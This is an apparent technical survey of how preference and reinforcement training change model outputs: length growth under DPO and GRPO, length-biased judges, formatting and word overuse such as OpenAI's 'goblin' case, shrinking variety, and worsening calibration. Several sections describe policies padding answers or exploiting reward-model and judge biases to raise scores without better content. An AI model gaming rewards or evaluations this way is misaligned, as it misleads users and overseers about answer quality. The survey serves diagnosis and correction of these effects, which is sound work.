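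Some of this growth comes from the DPO loss itself. The loss compares log-probabilities summed over tokens, so a longer response has more tokens that can change the sum. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that the loss is sensitive to length, and a corrected version of the loss shortened outputs by 10–40% while performance improved.

### How GRPO favours long wrong answers

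Responses often get longer under verifiable rewards as well. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning without a supervised stage, wrote steadily longer solutions as it improved, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO's division by response length can cause part of such growth.

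Suppose the model samples eight solutions to a maths problem, four right and four wrong. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so each right solution has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Suppose also that some solutions have 200 tokens and others 1,000.

1. The check gives every wrong solution the same score, so a short one and a long one both have an advantage of −1.
2. GRPO divides each solution's contribution by its length. Each token in the short wrong solution gets a push of −0.005, and each token in the long one gets −0.001.
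3. Without the division, every token would get the full −1, and the long solution would be pushed down five times as hard in total. The division cancels that difference, so long wrong solutions survive more often than the reward alone would allow.
4. For right solutions the signs flip. Tokens in short ones get the stronger upward push, which favours brevity.

Over many updates, the model's incorrect responses get longer, while training favors shorter correct ones. Dr. GRPO corrects this by dividing by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of the response length. It also stops dividing advantages by the standard deviation, because that division gave extra weight to very easy and very hard questions.

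Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition maths questions. Solutions grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. When the rise slowed, solutions kept getting longer under GRPO but levelled off under Dr. GRPO. On the test benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter and its accuracy was similar. Liu and colleagues also found GRPO's division by response length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. Replications of R1-Zero that used PPO were therefore exposed to the same bias.

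Two later papers support the account. *RL in Name Only* (2025) compared supervised variants of the training and found that outputs were longer when the model learned from wrong responses as well as right ones. In *R²PO* (2026), right answers to school maths problems stayed at 212 tokens between an early GRPO checkpoint and a later one, while wrong answers grew from 281 to 295. The second comparison is limited evidence because it used only 100 test questions, few of which would have produced wrong answers.

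Dividing by a constant instead of by response length doesn't suit every run. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents an open Amazon recipe that takes a 106-billion-parameter model through eight training stages. The team kept the division by length when training the model to search the web, because some trajectories ran to 100,000 tokens and the longest ones would have dominated each update under a constant divisor.

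### Useful reasoning and padding

Responses still grow somewhat after the correction, and some of that growth helps. During Rufus-Air's coding stage, solutions lengthened until 11–28% of them hit the 64,000-token cap. After the team doubled the cap, truncation nearly disappeared and the reward rose from 0.34 to 0.42.

A single run can also produce both kinds of change. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths with plain GRPO. On the 2024 AIME, a hard school competition, its solutions shortened from 13,213 to 11,079 tokens as accuracy rose from 52.4% to 57.1%. On the easier MATH-500 benchmark, they lengthened from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. The length-controlled version scored 94.0% on MATH-500 with 1,764 tokens, so the thousand tokens plain GRPO added look like padding.

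Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, looked for the point where extra reasoning stops improving accuracy. They trained many policies from three starting models, varying the method and strength of length control while keeping the rest of the set-up matched. In most settings, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, then flattened or fell. On AIME 2024, the best length-penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base reached 24.7% accuracy at about 6,600 tokens, compared with 19.5% at over 12,000 tokens for the unpenalised version. Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, as its unpenalised policy did as well as the best penalised one or slightly better.

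The peak arose because, as solutions got longer, the most common answer to each problem was right more often, but individual samples also differed from it more. The intermediate length is therefore better for a product that samples one solution, while a product that takes a majority vote over many samples may still gain from longer reasoning.

These results concern reasoning, which users often don't read. The length of the visible answer can drift separately. Chang and colleagues observed that visible answers grew longer over supervised fine-tuning and the later stages that rewarded outcomes, without becoming correspondingly more useful, so they added a last stage with a reward model and a length penalty. They observed this growth in one pipeline, without a controlled comparison.

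### When answers get shorter

Responses got shorter in several recent reinforcement learning runs, for reasons that differed between runs, although growth is common enough that people sometimes treat it as a law.

A reward can favour short answers without an explicit term for length. In Rufus-Air's instruction-following stage, a response earned a reward only if it met every condition on a list, such as a word limit or a required keyword. Average length fell from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600, and the visible answers shortened too, because padding sometimes broke a condition. When the team added about ten conditions per prompt for desirable but optional content, the policy began writing long, redundant answers to meet as many of them as possible.

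A starting model that often hits the token limit can also gain by writing shorter responses. In *GlyphBench* (2026), reinforcement learning cut average output on a set of reasoning problems from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700, and accuracy rose. The share of responses that hit the 32,000-token cap fell from 23% to 7%. If a truncated response earns no reward, long responses will have a lower average reward, and the covariance rule predicts that responses will get shorter.

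With the same algorithm, the choice of training questions can determine whether responses grow or shrink. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a vision-language model whose responses became much shorter when it trained on one dataset, but longer when the training mix also included a maths dataset. The choice of algorithm can also affect length when the reward is the same. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) rewarded only correct final answers, and its method converged to much shorter responses than GRPO.

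Shorter responses aren't always better. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO drove responses to nearly zero length, as the policy learned to answer without reasoning. With an added reward for the reasoning steps but no length penalty, responses grew without limit. Using both the reasoning reward and a length penalty kept length stable.

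A forecast should also allow for reversals within a run. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) notes that length often rises early and falls later, and that a short context window during training may shorten outputs by itself. A team that adds a length penalty and a 4,000-token context limit at the same time can't tell which one shortened the outputs.

### Judges that hide the problem

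Teams often evaluate chat models by using another language model as a judge to pick the better of two answers. If the judge and the reward model are both biased towards longer answers, padding raises both the training reward and the evaluation score without improving the answers.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how much a model's win rate changes when it is told to be more or less verbose. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. The baseline's win rate against itself is 50% by definition. The same model won 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

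Their remedy estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

P(model wins) = σ(model term + φ · tanh(d) + instruction term)

Here d is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by the standard deviation of such differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's decisions for that model. The tanh function flattens, so each further increase in length has a smaller effect. After fitting the regression, they set d to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

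Suppose a model has a 60% chance of winning on an instruction, which is 0.41 in log-odds. Its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and φ is 0.8. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61. Subtracting it leaves log-odds of −0.20, which is a 45% chance of winning.

After this correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise and detailed prompts. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous pairs of answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models that had been through reward fine-tuning dropped the most places in the ranking.

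Human voters may favour length too, so a corrected score that agrees with Chatbot Arena may still be biased towards long answers. In the Arena preference data that Chang and colleagues examined, chosen answers averaged 1,055 tokens and rejected ones 624. Some of that gap may be justified, since a question about tax or a software fault often needs a long answer. The regression doesn't separate needed detail from padding, so it will undervalue a model whose answers are longer because they contain more needed detail. The corrected score is most useful alongside the raw win rate. If both rise, quality has probably improved. If only the raw rate rises, longer answers are the likely reason.

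### What to log

Average length is too coarse to diagnose anything by itself. A team needs these measurements on a fixed set of prompts, for the starting model and every saved checkpoint:

- tokens of reasoning and tokens of visible answer, counted separately;
- length of right and wrong answers, split by the difficulty of the prompt;
- the median and the 90th percentile, because growth may be confined to a few responses;
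- the share of responses that hit the token limit, and how training treats them;
- reward within length bands, for any learned reward;
- raw and length-controlled win rates, from a judge other than the reward model.

In Rufus-Air's search stage, the number of searches per question rose late in training, and the percentiles helped show that the long searches were productive rather than aimless. The median successful attempt still made about 25 tool calls, but the 90th percentile had risen from 40 to 54.5, and the success rate of attempts with more than 45 calls had risen from 24% to 43%.

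Prompts with an explicit limit, such as "answer in two sentences", are an easy way to detect length drift. NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) describes a production team that saw outputs lengthen under PPO and used prompts with length and format constraints to decide when to stop training.

Several patterns in these logs point to padding:

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
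| Length rises while accuracy stays flat | Padding, or an optimiser bias; *What Broke & Why* suggests trying Dr. GRPO |
| Wrong answers lengthen and right ones don't | Division by response length in the loss |
| Reward rises overall but not within length bands | The reward model is scoring length or something that comes with it |
| Raw win rate rises and the length-controlled rate doesn't | The judge favours length |
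| Answers to easy prompts lengthen with no gain | Padding, even if hard prompts benefit |
| Visible answers lengthen under a check on the final result | Drift in text that the reward doesn't score |

The first row is the warning practitioners encounter most directly, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, describes the correction as a one-line change. For the other rows, the most direct test is to cut the suspected padding from a few dozen answers and show both versions to readers who know the subject. If they miss nothing, a penalty can safely remove the padding. If they ask for some of it back, the extra length included useful content, and the penalty should be weaker or apply only to the prompts where nobody missed the cut text.

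## Formatting, word choice and variety

Most reward models score bold text and lists higher, as they do longer answers. They differ so widely in how they score emojis, exclamation marks and links that the direction of drift depends on which reward is used. Word choice is harder to predict, since nobody can list in advance every word that might spread. Variety is a property of a set of responses, and it can shrink even when the reward favours no particular style.

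### Which formats raise the score

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took responses that contained a particular format, removed only that format, and had preference models compare the two versions. They built 200 pairs for each format. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model picked the formatted version, counting a tie as half. A model unaffected by formatting would score about 50%.

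| Preference model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% |
| Zephyr-Beta, a DPO model | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 72.0% | 58.0% |

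Five of the six reward models favour bold, so a team could guess the direction of that preference without seeing its own reward model. The preference for emojis ranges from 15% to 97%, so a team would need to measure it on the actual reward. OffsetBias, which is FsfairX retrained to remove other biases, prefers lists more strongly than FsfairX does.

A small number of examples can produce such a preference. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing bold or lists from a dataset of about 72,000 comparisons, then added back pairs that differed only in format and in which the formatted version won. With no added pairs, the reward model picked the list version 51% of the time. Adding roughly 100 pairs, or 0.14% of the dataset, raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%. So few pairs probably sufficed because only the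 format could explain the label in them, and the rest of the data didn't contradict a preference for it.

The preference for bold and lists carried over into the policy. DPO made an instruction-tuned Llama model use more of both with all four reward models that Zhang and colleagues tried, including the one trained on data with those formats removed. PPO and iterative DPO, which both score fresh samples from the current policy during training, increased the formatting more than DPO on a fixed set of samples did.

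### Where people disagree with the reward model

A reward model that favours lists may be accurately reflecting what annotators like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) directly compared reward model preferences with human ones. The study used a language model to rewrite an answer so that it exaggerated one feature (length, list structure, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy), then to rewrite the result to undo the change. It compared these two rewritten versions so that traces of the rewriting would not affect the comparison. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and their majority vote was taken as the human preference.

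Across the features, models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The details matter more than the average:

- Models picked the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people liked it about as much, and reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of pairs.
- For jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with people on more than half the pairs, so a coin toss would have matched people better.
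- Reward models favoured sycophantic answers about as often as people did. Language models acting as judges favoured them 75–85% of the time, against about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of this to the comparisons used to train all four reward models. Annotators had chosen the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two used it, and the response with list structure 65.5% of the time when only one had it. In the controlled pairs, the features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices on average and at +0.36 with a reward model's.

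Win counts like these overstate how strongly a model favours a feature. A 54.4% preference corresponds to a score difference of about 0.18 under the Bradley-Terry formula. A reward model that had learned exactly that difference and nothing else about the pair would score the jargon version higher every time, giving a win rate of 100%. Forecasting drift requires the average score difference, which can be calculated from the same pairs.

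Because human preferences also favor lists, correcting towards those preferences will not remove them, so a team that wants prose has to ask for it.

### Formatting when the reward checks only the answer

Formatting also changes under verifiable rewards. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of a small Qwen model during 600 steps of GRPO on maths problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses this activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can label many features by the text that activates them most. Du and colleagues trained one autoencoder on all 13 checkpoints, so each feature kept its meaning throughout.

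Among features whose activity tracked the reward, those that rose were mostly active on paragraph breaks, newlines, markdown and the boundaries between reasoning steps. One paragraph-break feature correlated with reward at 0.93. Those that fell included features for the objects and units in the problem. About 86% of the total increase came in the first 50 steps, so a team that saves its first checkpoint at step 200 would miss most of the change.

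The correlation of 0.93 is limited evidence because reward rose over the run, and anything else that rose steadily across the 13 checkpoints would also correlate with it. Du and colleagues got stronger evidence by adding the directions of the amplified features to the starting model's activations, without training it. This raised the share of answers in the required wrapper from 9% to 60% and accuracy under the training check from 5% to 19%, compared with 53% and 17.5% for the trained model. When the grader accepted an answer in any format, the same intervention raised accuracy only from 27.5% to 33.3%.

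Much of the early gain was therefore in presentation, some of which was rewarded, because an answer outside the wrapper earned no reward. Paragraph breaks and markdown were not required, but they may have increased along with the rewarded wrapper because orderly steps tend to end in a properly wrapped answer. Not all formatting increased. In an instruction-tuned model, training suppressed features for heavy markdown, among other features.

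Du and colleagues measured these shifts at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so a team still needs to count formats in the output. A few regular expressions will find bold, bullets, headings and emojis. The counter should skip code blocks and formulas, where asterisks can be mistaken for bold. A dash that opens a line of dialogue can also be mistaken for a bullet. Longer answers tend to contain more formatting, so it's worth reporting both the share of responses that use each format and the number of uses per thousand words. Prompts that request a table or a list should be counted separately, because following an instruction isn't drift.

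### Overused words

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Llama 3.2-3B, one before and one after fine-tuning, continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. They compared how often each word appeared in the continuations. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2 and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The fine-tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the pretrained one, and all but one of these were also more common in its continuations than in the real second halves.

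This comparison covers both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so it cannot show which one made the words more common. Juzek and Ward argue that preference training is the most likely cause, and they tested part of that argument. They generated many abstracts from the same notes and chose 30 pairs of similar length, each with one abstract that used many of the suspect words and one that used few. They recruited 400 participants from countries like those where AI companies often hire annotators, and kept 4,039 ratings after removing careless ones. Participants picked the version with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time.

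If the preference is real, it is large enough to matter, because with β at 0.04 the exact solution would multiply the odds of the word-rich version by about 11.

The evidence for it is weak, however. The result is significant in a simple test that treats all the ratings as independent. But the paper's regression, which allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only one and a half standard errors above an even split. The tiny p-value reported for that regression comes from testing whether the preference differs from zero, not from 50%. Also, when the word-rich version contained "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time.

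Overuse extends beyond English and beyond single words. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes a later study in which Juzek compared GPT-4.1's output with human news text in 34 languages. GPT-4.1 overused a verb meaning something like "emphasize" in 24 of them, so a blocklist of English words would miss much of the overuse.

It is also unclear why language models often use the "not X but Y" construction. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) says preference training is probably the main source but acknowledges that its comparison of human text with tuned models can't establish this. *Not X, but When* (2026) found that commercial models used the Mandarin equivalent 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 in human text. Among twelve open checkpoints of 7 to 8 billion parameters, taken before and after supervised fine-tuning and in some cases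 after DPO, the rate ranged from 0 to 1.4 and was below 0.5 for ten. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning and DPO therefore don't reliably produce frequent use of the construction, at least at that size.

A word-frequency detector compares how often words appear in the starting and fine-tuned models' answers to the same prompts. Its most common error comes from words that are very rare in the starting model's answers. In Juzek and Ward's corpus of 2.3 million words, a baseline rate of 0.6 per million is about one occurrence, so the reported 8,342% increase for "nuanced" could have been half or double that by chance. Topic words also cause false positives. "Radar" appeared on the list of words that increased because a few source abstracts were about radar and only the fine-tuned model stayed on that subject. Counting the responses that contain a word, rather than its total occurrences, keeps one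 abstract from dominating, and a minimum count removes the most unstable ratios.

### How a personality reward spread goblins

In the studies above, the reward behind the overused words can only be inferred. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which the company had access to the reward, the training samples and the usage data. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

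The first clue was that the words were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared nearly 80 times as often per response as it did in all other responses. The personality's system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which could explain some of the difference but not the growth.

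OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This comparison measured the reward gap within prompts after the fact. Running it on samples from the starting model could have shown the direction of drift in advance, if someone had thought to check for these words.

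It would not have shown how far the habit would spread. The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions rose there, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. Training on shared weights may have raised the odds of the words by a similar factor everywhere, from a much lower starting point outside the personality. OpenAI then reused some model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and it found many creature words in that data for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy option but mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

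OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words from training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company instead added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding product. Filtering required human judgement because "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

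OpenAI's account is good evidence that the reward favoured the words, but weaker evidence that the habit spread to other prompts, because OpenAI reports no matched run without the Nerdy reward. Habits don't always spread beyond the training prompts. In one heavily trained run, Du and colleagues saw answers to the training problems shrink from 205 tokens to 9, while answers to other maths benchmarks kept their normal length. A team should measure style words both on prompts where the reward applies and on prompts where it doesn't.

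### Why variety falls without a preferred style

Suppose a user asks for a story idea, and the starting model has ten equally good ones, each with a 10% chance. A reward model will rarely give ten different texts identical scores, so let the scores be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, assigned in arbitrary order. The exact solution gives the top idea a 63% chance when β is 0.1 and a 92% chance when β is 0.04. On the next prompt, a different kind of idea may score highest. The answers to each prompt therefore become more alike, even though no theme or tone becomes more common when averaged over many prompts.

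The standard measure of this spread is entropy, the average of −log π(y|x) over the policy's own responses. It is high when probability is spread over many responses and zero when one response is certain. The covariance rule applies here too. As 1/β increases, the entropy of the ideal policy changes at the rate

−Cov(log π(y|x), r(x, y))

with the covariance taken under the policy at that point. Entropy falls when likelier responses tend to score higher. It can rise at first if the best response is rare: moving a correct answer from 10% to 50% increases the spread. Once high-scoring responses have become the likely ones, however, the covariance is positive and further optimisation narrows the output.

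A slight preference for familiar text, often called typicality bias, speeds this up. Suppose the reward includes α · log π₀(y|x), so that responses the starting model finds likelier score a little higher. The exact solution is then proportional to

π₀(y|x)^(1 + α/β)

which sharpens the starting distribution even if all the responses are equally good. Take three answers with starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and set α to 0.1. Annotators would choose the first over the third only 52% of the time. With β at 0.1, the shares become 66%, 24% and 11%, and with β at 0.04 they become 83%, 14% and 3%. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, cites evidence from Jiang and colleagues that reward models and language-model judges do prefer the most common outputs.

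A verifiable reward gives every correct answer the same score, so any loss of variety among correct answers must have another cause, such as chance in which answers are sampled.

### Which stage narrows the output

Supervised fine-tuning, which comes before any reward, also narrows output. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much variety was lost at each stage for the openly documented Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, to measure how far apart the answers were. The table gives each change as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

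| Stage | Think version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left at the end | 38 | 34 |

The Think version learned to reason from the outputs of only two teacher models. Supervised training for the Instruct version started from the Think version's fine-tuned checkpoint, used data from more sources, and restored about 40% of the lost variety. Supervised training can therefore increase variety as well as reduce it. DPO then reduced variety far more in the Instruct version, which had more left to lose. Because the same algorithm had such different effects, we can predict little about the loss of variety from the choice of algorithm alone.

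Karouzos and colleagues also examined models trained with verifiable rewards directly from the pretrained model. These kept 93% of its variety, but this may be because the training changed little overall. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they got 50–61% right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the pretrained model. In the Instruct version, however, reinforcement learning on its own removed 37% of the pretrained model's variety on those same problems.

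Parikh reached a similar conclusion with a simpler test. He asked for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and sampled 20 answers at each stage of three open pipelines. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1, entropy fell from 3.19 to 1.35 at supervised fine-tuning, then to 1.15 after DPO and 1.09 after reinforcement learning. In Tülu 3, the later stages hardly changed it. Part of the first drop comes from the model learning to answer the question at all. The pretrained models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56–68% of categories. Supervised training didn't raise that share, although in the largest model it concentrated more probability on that answer.

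A habit can become more common at one training stage and less common at the next, as happened with the word "serendipity". When Parikh asked 105 models to pick any word, they chose it 46% of the time. The pretrained OLMo 3.1 never chose it in 199 attempts. The rate rose to 14% after supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. Someone who compared only the pretrained and final models would see a small rise and might attribute it to the reward, even though the rate fell during both reward stages.

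Neither study isolates the effect of PPO against a learned reward model, the classic form of RLHF. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work by Kirk and colleagues, who found that RLHF reduced variety among answers to the same prompt and across different prompts. Karouzos and colleagues also did not vary the data alone, so their evidence that data matters comes from comparing two pipelines that differ in several ways.

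A team can roughly separate the causes of lost variety in its own model. Measuring variety before and after supervised fine-tuning gives that stage's share. The team can then run best-of-N repeatedly on the supervised model, choosing N so that the average reward matches the trained policy's. If the selected answers are as similar to each other as the policy's answers are, the reward accounts for the remaining loss. If the policy's answers are much more similar, the optimiser is a likely cause.

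### How much of the loss matters

Some of the variety lost in fine-tuning consists of wrong answers that the model no longer gives. To account for this, Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurement on correct answers only. On a benchmark of instructions with checkable constraints, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was a loss of variety among correct answers. The figure was 57–64% for maths, 38% for one coding benchmark and under 10% for another.

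Sampling more than once helps less when a model's correct answers vary less. On GSM8K, a majority vote over 16 samples improved the pretrained model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but the Think version's by only 0.4. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, voting made every model worse because the repeated answer was often the misconception. The effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, though a judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. Training therefore benefits a reader who wants one story but may not benefit a publisher who wants a hundred.

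Karouzos and colleagues found that forcing the Think models to answer without visible reasoning lowered accuracy and left the answers as alike as before. Parikh, however, found that 22 of 25 commercial models gave less conventional one-word answers with reasoning off. Parikh compared each model's answers with those of other models, while Karouzos and colleagues compared answers from the same model.

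Measures of variety often disagree on the same outputs. As the Think version was trained, the score for variety in its stories' word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance between the stories' meanings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Judged only by a count of distinct phrases, the stories would have seemed to become more varied. Embedding distances are misleading when answers differ mainly in length or layout. In a pilot, Parikh found that such a measure ranked the model ernie-4.5 as the clearest outlier in content, although its one-word answers were among the more conventional. Exact matching of short answers avoids both problems but doesn't measure tone or plot.

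Sampling settings can make variety appear to change when it hasn't, or hide a real change. Of the 105 models Parikh reached through a commercial service, 47 did not apply the requested temperature of zero, which should make a model give its most likely answer each time. Comparisons between checkpoints therefore need the same temperature, prompts and number of samples, on a server the team controls. Splitting one checkpoint's samples in half and comparing the halves shows how much difference chance alone produces.

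## Confidence and hedging

Training that makes a model's answers more alike also makes each answer more probable. Developers often use token probabilities to decide which answers to trust, but users see only the text, including stated confidence ("I am 90% sure") and hedging words such as "probably" and "I think". Training can change token probabilities, stated confidence or hedging without changing the other two. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026), adding "certainly" to statements made two instruction-tuned Gemma models less overconfident, as measured by their token probabilities, even though the word expresses confidence.

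### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its confidence implies, so nine in ten of the answers it gives at 90% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) · |accuracy − average confidence|

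Suppose a model gives ten answers at two levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.10 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.20 |

Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. If the model had put 60% on all ten answers, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't show which four were wrong. A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The answers in the table have an AUROC of 0.71, while a model that always gives 60% has 0.5, the same as assigning confidence at random.

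ECE also changes with accuracy, even when confidence stays the same. A model that states 100% confidence in every answer and gets six in ten right has an ECE of 0.4. If training raises that to eight in ten, its ECE halves to 0.2. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE (0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75 in the table). In other cases, the sum is an upper limit on average confidence. Readers can therefore estimate how far confidence drifted even when a paper reports only accuracy and ECE.

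### Token probabilities

OpenAI reported the best-known early case in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the pretrained model's probabilities for the options closely matched how often those options were right. The match was much worse after post-training. The comparison covers all of post-training at once, so it can't show which stage caused the decline.

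There is a good theoretical reason to suspect the reward. Take a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, where answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. Let p be the probability that the model gives A. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning maximise the log-probability of the right answer, which is on average

0.6 · log p + 0.4 · log(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 0.6, so the probability ends up equal to the accuracy. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one averages

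0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

Expected reward is highest when the policy always answers A (p = 1), but the policy's probability for A then carries no information about how often A is right. With a KL penalty and β = 0.1, the exact solution gives A a probability of 92%.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) makes this argument more generally and compares three models from one lineage. The pretrained Mistral-7B and a supervised version were better calibrated than a version also trained with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also used the same data for each training method. Qwen3-4B stayed well calibrated after supervised training, but reinforcement learning and DPO made its calibration worse. The DPO result may not apply to ordinary preference data, because the rejected response to each maths or trivia question was an empty string. *Learning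 Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that output entropy fell steadily throughout training with a learned reward model.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual queries and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%.

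| Model | Confident errors, before → after | ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 0.066 → 0.371 |

Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points in every pair, so confidence doesn't account for all of the rise in ECE. For Llama-3.1-8B, about two fifths of the rise comes from lower accuracy.

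The prompt format accounts for more of the overconfidence than Huang and colleagues suggest. They attribute most of it to the changed weights because, even without the chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's), confident errors were 4 to 14 times as common as in the pretrained models. But in their counts, removing the template eliminated about half of the extra errors for Mistral-7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama-3-8B. One possible reason is that the confidence score is averaged over all the tokens in a reply, so a wordier model would score higher without being any surer of the fact. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.3 by itself but 0.95 in a reply with 24 near-certain tokens.

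Distorted probabilities can still rank answers well, in which case a correction fitted afterwards is enough to calibrate them. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o Mini assigned a probability of 1.0 to its answer on 45.7% of MMLU questions. After a fitted adjustment, the average expected calibration error (ECE) across models was below 5% on most benchmarks. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning gave the best signal for identifying reliable completed reasoning traces, while supervised training was particularly effective for deciding when to stop a trace early.

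Fine-tuning can also make confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, which rescaling the confidence scores can't fix. Huang and colleagues sampled repeated answers and measured how much their meanings varied. This measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in pretrained models, but only 0.51, close to chance, in instruction-tuned models, because the tuned models tended to repeat the same false answer.

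### What raters and reward models prefer

Most of the direct evidence on hedging words comes from *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024). The paper sorted expressions into weakeners ("I'm not sure, maybe it's") and strengtheners ("I'm 100% certain it's"), and compared GPT-3 and Llama 2 models before and after RLHF. When prompted to indicate how certain they were, the models used more weakeners than strengtheners before RLHF, and more strengtheners than weakeners after it.

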